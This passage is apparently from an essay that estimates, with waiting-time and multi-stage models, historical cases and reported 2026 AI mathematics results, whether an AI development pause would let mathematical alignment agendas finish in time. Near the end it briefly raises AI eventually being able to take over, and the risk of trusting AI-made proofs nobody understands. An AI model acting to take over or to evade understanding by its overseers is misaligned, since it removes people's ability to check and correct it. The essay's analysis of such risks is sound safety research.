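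If completable agendas take 60 years on average, eight years without completion is weaker evidence that this one can't be completed, and the chance that it can be falls only to 47%. But even if it can be completed, researchers would have only a 28% chance of finishing it in the next 20 years, so the overall chance of completion in that time is about 13%.

| Average time, if completable | Next 5 years | Next 20 years | Next 40 years | Ever |
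|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 9% | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| 60 years | 4% | 13% | 23% | 47% |

The benefit of a pause is the chance of finishing in time with it minus the chance without it. If dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in 5 years and a pause delays it by 20, the chance rises from 9% to 29% with the 20-year average, and from 4% to 16% with the 60-year average. No pause can raise the chance above the figure in the last column.

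The starting guess of 50% matters even more than the average time. With a 20-year average, a starting guess of 10% would now give the agenda a 4% chance of finishing in the next 20 years, while a starting guess of 90% would give it 54%. We can't tell from the agendas' records which guess is right.

The model also leaves out partial results. Suppose theorems as good as Kosoy's regret bounds are twice as likely to appear if her agenda is completable as if it isn't. The chance that it is completable then rises from 40% to 57%, and the chance of finishing in the next 20 years from 25% to 36%. But an agenda can produce good early theorems and still have an impossible goal, so a factor of two may be too high.

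### Three stages in a row

A constant yearly chance of success implies that eight years of work bring researchers no closer to the end. That is unrealistic for a programme whose results build on each other. In a second model, the goal is reachable and researchers must complete three more stages, one after another, each taking 15 years on average.

In 20 years, they have a 26% chance of finishing no stages, a 35% chance of finishing exactly one and a 23% chance of finishing exactly two. That leaves about a 15% chance of finishing all three. For a period of t years, with x = t/15, the chance is

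1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2)

After 40 years, x is 2.67 and the chance is about 50%. The second 20 years add 35 percentage points, more than twice as much as the first 20. In the single-wait model, by contrast, the first 20 years add 25 points and the next 20 add about 9 (using the 20-year average). So people who agree that an agenda is promising could still disagree about whether a short pause is worth much.

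The three-stage figures are upper estimates of the chance of completion, because researchers may not know about all the stages and an undiscovered stage can only add time.

| Stages that really remain | 20 years | 40 years | 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 50% | 76% |
| 4 | 5% | 28% | 57% |
| 5 | 1% | 13% | 37% |

This is a serious concern for these agendas. In the 2025 update of *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell called the search for their next major piece of theory "wide open", and Kosoy expects new problems to appear alongside her original five. The figures in the table are also conditional on the goal being reachable, so a reader who thinks there is only a 50% chance of that would halve them all.

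The estimate is an upper bound only if the stages take an average of 15 years each and must be done in order. If different teams could work on all three at once, they would have a 40% chance of finishing within 20 years and an 81% chance within 40. Kosoy's view that much of her agenda can proceed in parallel therefore matters a lot if it is true, though somebody would still have to merge the results into one theory.

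### How long did other hard problems take?

*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a 2020 study by Bergal for the research group AI Impacts, provides data on how long conjectures take to resolve. The group collected conjectures that Wikipedia mentioned in 2014, recorded when they were posed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. The data include unsolved conjectures, because a problem that has been open for 80 years shows that some problems take at least that long.

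An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely. At that rate, mathematicians have an 11% chance of resolving a given open conjecture in the next 20 years and 21% in the next 40. The single-wait model gives similar chances for a 60-year average, 13% and 23%.

The sample has opposing biases. People may remember an old conjecture because somebody solved it, which would make solutions look faster than they are. A conjecture may also be famous because it is unusually hard, which would make solutions look slower than they are. The sample also has few data points for the longest waits, so the far end of the curve could easily be wrong.

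Individual conjectures within an agenda fit this comparison fairly well. Kosoy's uniqueness conjecture, for example, was a definite claim that somebody could refute. A whole agenda fits it much less well, because researchers still have to decide what many of the claims should be. An agenda might also succeed even if some of its conjectures are false, as long as others can replace them.

No amount of time would have been enough to achieve the original goal of Hilbert's programme. In the 1920s, David Hilbert wanted to write mathematics as a set of formal rules and prove, using only simple methods that nobody disputed, that the rules could never lead to a contradiction. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent set of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Hilbert's simple methods were weaker than such a set of rules, so most logicians concluded that his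 original goal was impossible.

That took about a decade, but it can take much longer to learn that a goal is impossible. In 1900 Hilbert asked for a procedure that could tell whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that mathematicians have known only since 1970 that no such procedure exists.

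Nobody has proved a result as damaging as Gödel's about the three alignment agendas, so Hilbert's programme mainly supports giving some weight to the possibility that they cannot be completed. It also shows the value of a precise goal. Gödel could refute Hilbert because Hilbert had said clearly what he wanted, whereas it is hard to imagine a proof that nobody can understand abstraction well enough. The failed programme was still useful, because work on Hilbert's questions helped to create the theory of computation.

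Information theory had more success. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate at which messages can get through with almost no errors, and that some codes come as close to this limit as we like. But his proof relied on random codes, which were far too slow to decode. In the early 1960s Robert Gallager invented a practical kind of code that could have come close to the limit, but it was hard to run on the computers of the time and most engineers forgot about it. Engineers didn't get close until 1993, with a different kind called turbo codes.

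Even after a correct and famous theorem, the gap between theory and practice took 45 years to close. The comparison fits Kosoy's regret bounds and Wentworth's translation theorem, which both show that something exists or is possible without giving engineers a usable method. It is too optimistic in one respect, because engineers could test a new code easily and a bad code did little harm, but it may also be too pessimistic, because researchers now have much faster computers and AI systems that can do mathematics.

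### What extra years do to each bottleneck

A pause adds calendar time, but each agenda also needs people, money and information about real AI systems.

Extra time most directly helps thinking that has to happen in sequence. Wentworth and Lorell could not have stated their translation theorem before they had defined natural latents, and a larger team might not have found the definition any sooner. A pause would give this kind of work the time it needs. But work that takes 40 years will probably outlast the careers of the people who started it, and unless they teach it to others, it could be forgotten for a while, as Gallager's codes were.

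Training new theorists can make the later years of a pause much more productive than the early ones. Suppose a field has three theorists, and every theorist trains one more every five years. After 20 years there would be 48. The field would have done 225 person-years of research by then, compared with 60 if it had stayed the same size. This matters most for Kosoy, who thinks the number of theorists is her main bottleneck.

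A recent success in mathematical physics gives her view some support. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten said that Balaban's programme had no obvious fatal flaw but was very complicated, and he believes "ten Balabans" would have finished it by the 1990s.

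If Witten is right, much of the delay came from a shortage of people who could do the work. But Balaban had left a route for others to follow. Witten sees no such route for the other, unsolved half of the Yang–Mills problem, proving that the theory predicts no massless particles, and he guesses that a solution is far off. Kosoy's numbered research directions are somewhat like Balaban's route. Wentworth and Lorell are closer to having no route, so extra people would mostly join the search for one.

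Extra time wouldn't by itself bring in more funding. Employing 48 theorists would cost nearly $10m a year, at roughly what Kosoy's group spent per person in one year, and somebody would have to keep paying after the first decade without a finished theory. A pause could increase funding by convincing governments that they need a solution before they can lift it. It could also make the problem seem less urgent, and AI companies that can't sell better models might cut their research budgets. I don't know which effect would be larger.

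### Could theory stall without new systems?

One argument against a long pause is that theorists need frontier systems to find out where they are wrong. UK AISI says there is a significant gap between how developers train models and how theorists describe training. Its agenda lists many practices and effects that nobody fully understands, including why certain batch sizes and learning rates work better than others and why a few values inside language models become enormous. Theorists working without frontier systems would probably not have guessed that these effects exist, and they might spend decades on a theory of the wrong kind of system.

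The best reply is that researchers already have far more systems than they can explain. A pause would stop companies from building more capable models, but researchers could still experiment on existing ones. ARC can't fully explain a network with only 432 weights, and it doesn't need a better frontier model to work on that. Another of UK AISI's puzzles, in which two identical training runs end in different solutions, can also be studied with small, cheap runs.

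Wentworth and Lorell also test their ideas on ordinary physical systems such as gases and magnets, which would be just as useful during a pause. But researchers would still need networks to study how a network stores an abstraction.

I think the stalling argument is weak for the first decade or two of a pause and stronger after that. By then, theorists might be able to explain every existing model, but they would still have to guess whether their theory covered models that can invent concepts nobody has seen. They could reduce the risk of guessing wrong by using one generation of existing models to make predictions about the next, but they couldn't remove it.

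Kosoy's more immediate problem is that her theory can't yet be applied to these systems. UK AISI asks for guarantees that apply to agents on frontier-scale hardware, and suggests looking for a simplicity-favouring prior that would let a computer both plan and calculate its regret in polynomial time. Finding one would be a useful milestone in any pause, since researchers could then compare the theory with working agents.

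Adoption, the last bottleneck, comes mostly after the theory is complete. Companies would need time to test a new method, train engineers to use it and replace their existing software. A pause helps because no company would lose its lead by spending five years on this work. But developers have little reason to prepare for a method that may never arrive, so adoption could add to the time the theory takes. If the research is expected to take 20 years, the pause would therefore need to be longer than that to cover adoption too.

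### When a month of AI mathematics replaces decades

Both models use years as the unit of time, on the assumption that researchers will keep working at about their current speed. Results from the second half of 2026 make that assumption doubtful, at least for mathematics.

On 1 September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the 68 for their importance and difficulty. An AI has to prove or disprove each claim in the proof assistant Lean, so a computer can check the proof.

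GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems with a budget of $300 and 72 hours for each. With larger budgets and repeated attempts it solved 5, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Four other models solved none. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems together had solved 17 by 29 October, and OpenAI had released many of those solutions at once.

That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that a result took, on average, about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

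According to Leech and colleagues, the apparent proofs include 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. With a half-life of 117 years, we would expect mathematicians to take about 33 years to solve 90 of 500 problems. If only 42% of the claims on that list are correct, the release would still represent about 13 years of progress at the old rate. The ranking and the half-life are both rough, but the conjecture data from before 2026 are clearly a poor guide to how long a well-stated problem will stay open now.

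I used 42% because that is the share of the main results that came with a complete Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the share was still about 42% in late November. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve. Those would be especially useful here, because the problems in alignment theory may resemble them more than the problems the model solved.

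A stronger result followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mathematicians had been unable to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof checkers.

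### Is human understanding still the limit?

Wentworth expects human understanding to remain the main bottleneck even if AI does some of the work, because someone has to tell real progress from worthless work. Much of the evidence from 2026 supports him.

The five physicists who checked the Yang–Mills proof confirmed that its Lean version corresponded to the right problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* says many recent AI papers are almost impossible for people to understand. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field from the October release. He found only seven relevant, and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

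A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that we have proved the right thing. Researchers led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof still solves the problem, but in a different way. A similar mismatch would be much more dangerous in a proof that PSI is aligned.

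Finding good definitions may be most of the work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis (2026) says his second-best theorem is surprisingly easy to prove once the preliminaries are right. An AI that can prove such a theorem in three hours is of limited use to Wentworth and Lorell, who haven't found the right preliminaries yet.

The case against Wentworth is that AI can also help people find definitions. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, which suggests that AI is good at showing where a claim fails. Researchers usually improve a definition by finding what is wrong with it. If Kosoy could have an AI search overnight for counterexamples to each new version of her uniqueness conjecture, she might get through more versions in a month than she now does in several years.

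AI may also be starting to invent its own concepts. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of a 1979 conjecture about which mathematical expressions a computer can evaluate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that several of the results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, and suggests that AI is creating general tools as well as solving separate problems. The formal checks are encouraging, though there was not yet a public record of a full review by independent mathematicians.

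People can also come to understand a proof after it is found. They soon compressed the Lean code for the Riemann Hypothesis to 300,000 lines, and then to 76,000. By early December, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, some leading mathematicians were beginning to understand the argument. If people can learn the main ideas of such a proof in a few months, human understanding is still a limit, but it may not take decades to overcome.

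In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to find many uses for the October results if and when they understand them, and points out that the alternative is to let AI do the understanding too. Alignment researchers have more reason than other mathematicians to avoid that alternative. They want a theory because they aren't sure they can trust AI, and they would have to trust AI to use a theory that only an AI understands.

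### How many years is a year?

We can put the disagreement into the three-stage model. Suppose that in each 15-year stage, researchers spend 10 years finding the right definitions and 5 proving theorems about them. If AI makes the proofs almost instant, each stage takes 10 years on average, and the chance of finishing in 20 years rises from 15% to 32%. If researchers instead spend 5 years on definitions and 10 on proofs, each stage takes 5 years on average and the chance rises to 76%. Wentworth's position implies roughly the first split, or one with an even larger share of the time spent on definitions.

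The speed-up will probably differ between agendas. Defector's essay argues that AI threatens deductive fields such as mathematics more than fields that need experiments. By that reasoning, Kosoy's agenda should benefit most, because many of its next steps are theorems. Wentworth's programme should benefit less, because it also depends on facts about how minds and physical systems work. Guaranteed safe AI gets much faster proofs, but engineers still have to measure the tank or the power grid before they can trust a model of it.

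Without a pause, the AI systems that speed up alignment theory will also speed up work on AI capabilities, so the deadline may approach as quickly as the theory advances. Yudkowsky had long treated a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) is more hopeful, and argues that it is lucky for safety that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across much of the real world. Extra time could bring a large benefit on either view, because alignment theorists would want to extend the period in which AI is excellent at mathematics but not yet able to take over.

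The starting date then matters almost as much as the length of the pause. If a pause had begun on 1 September 2026 and left researchers with GPT-6 Astra, they would have had an assistant that could solve 2 of Bloom's 68 problems on a small budget. If it had begun at the end of November and alignment researchers could use the newest models, they would have had far more help with proofs in every later year. But waiting for a better assistant also means letting developers build a more dangerous AI, and nobody knows how many more months of that would be safe.
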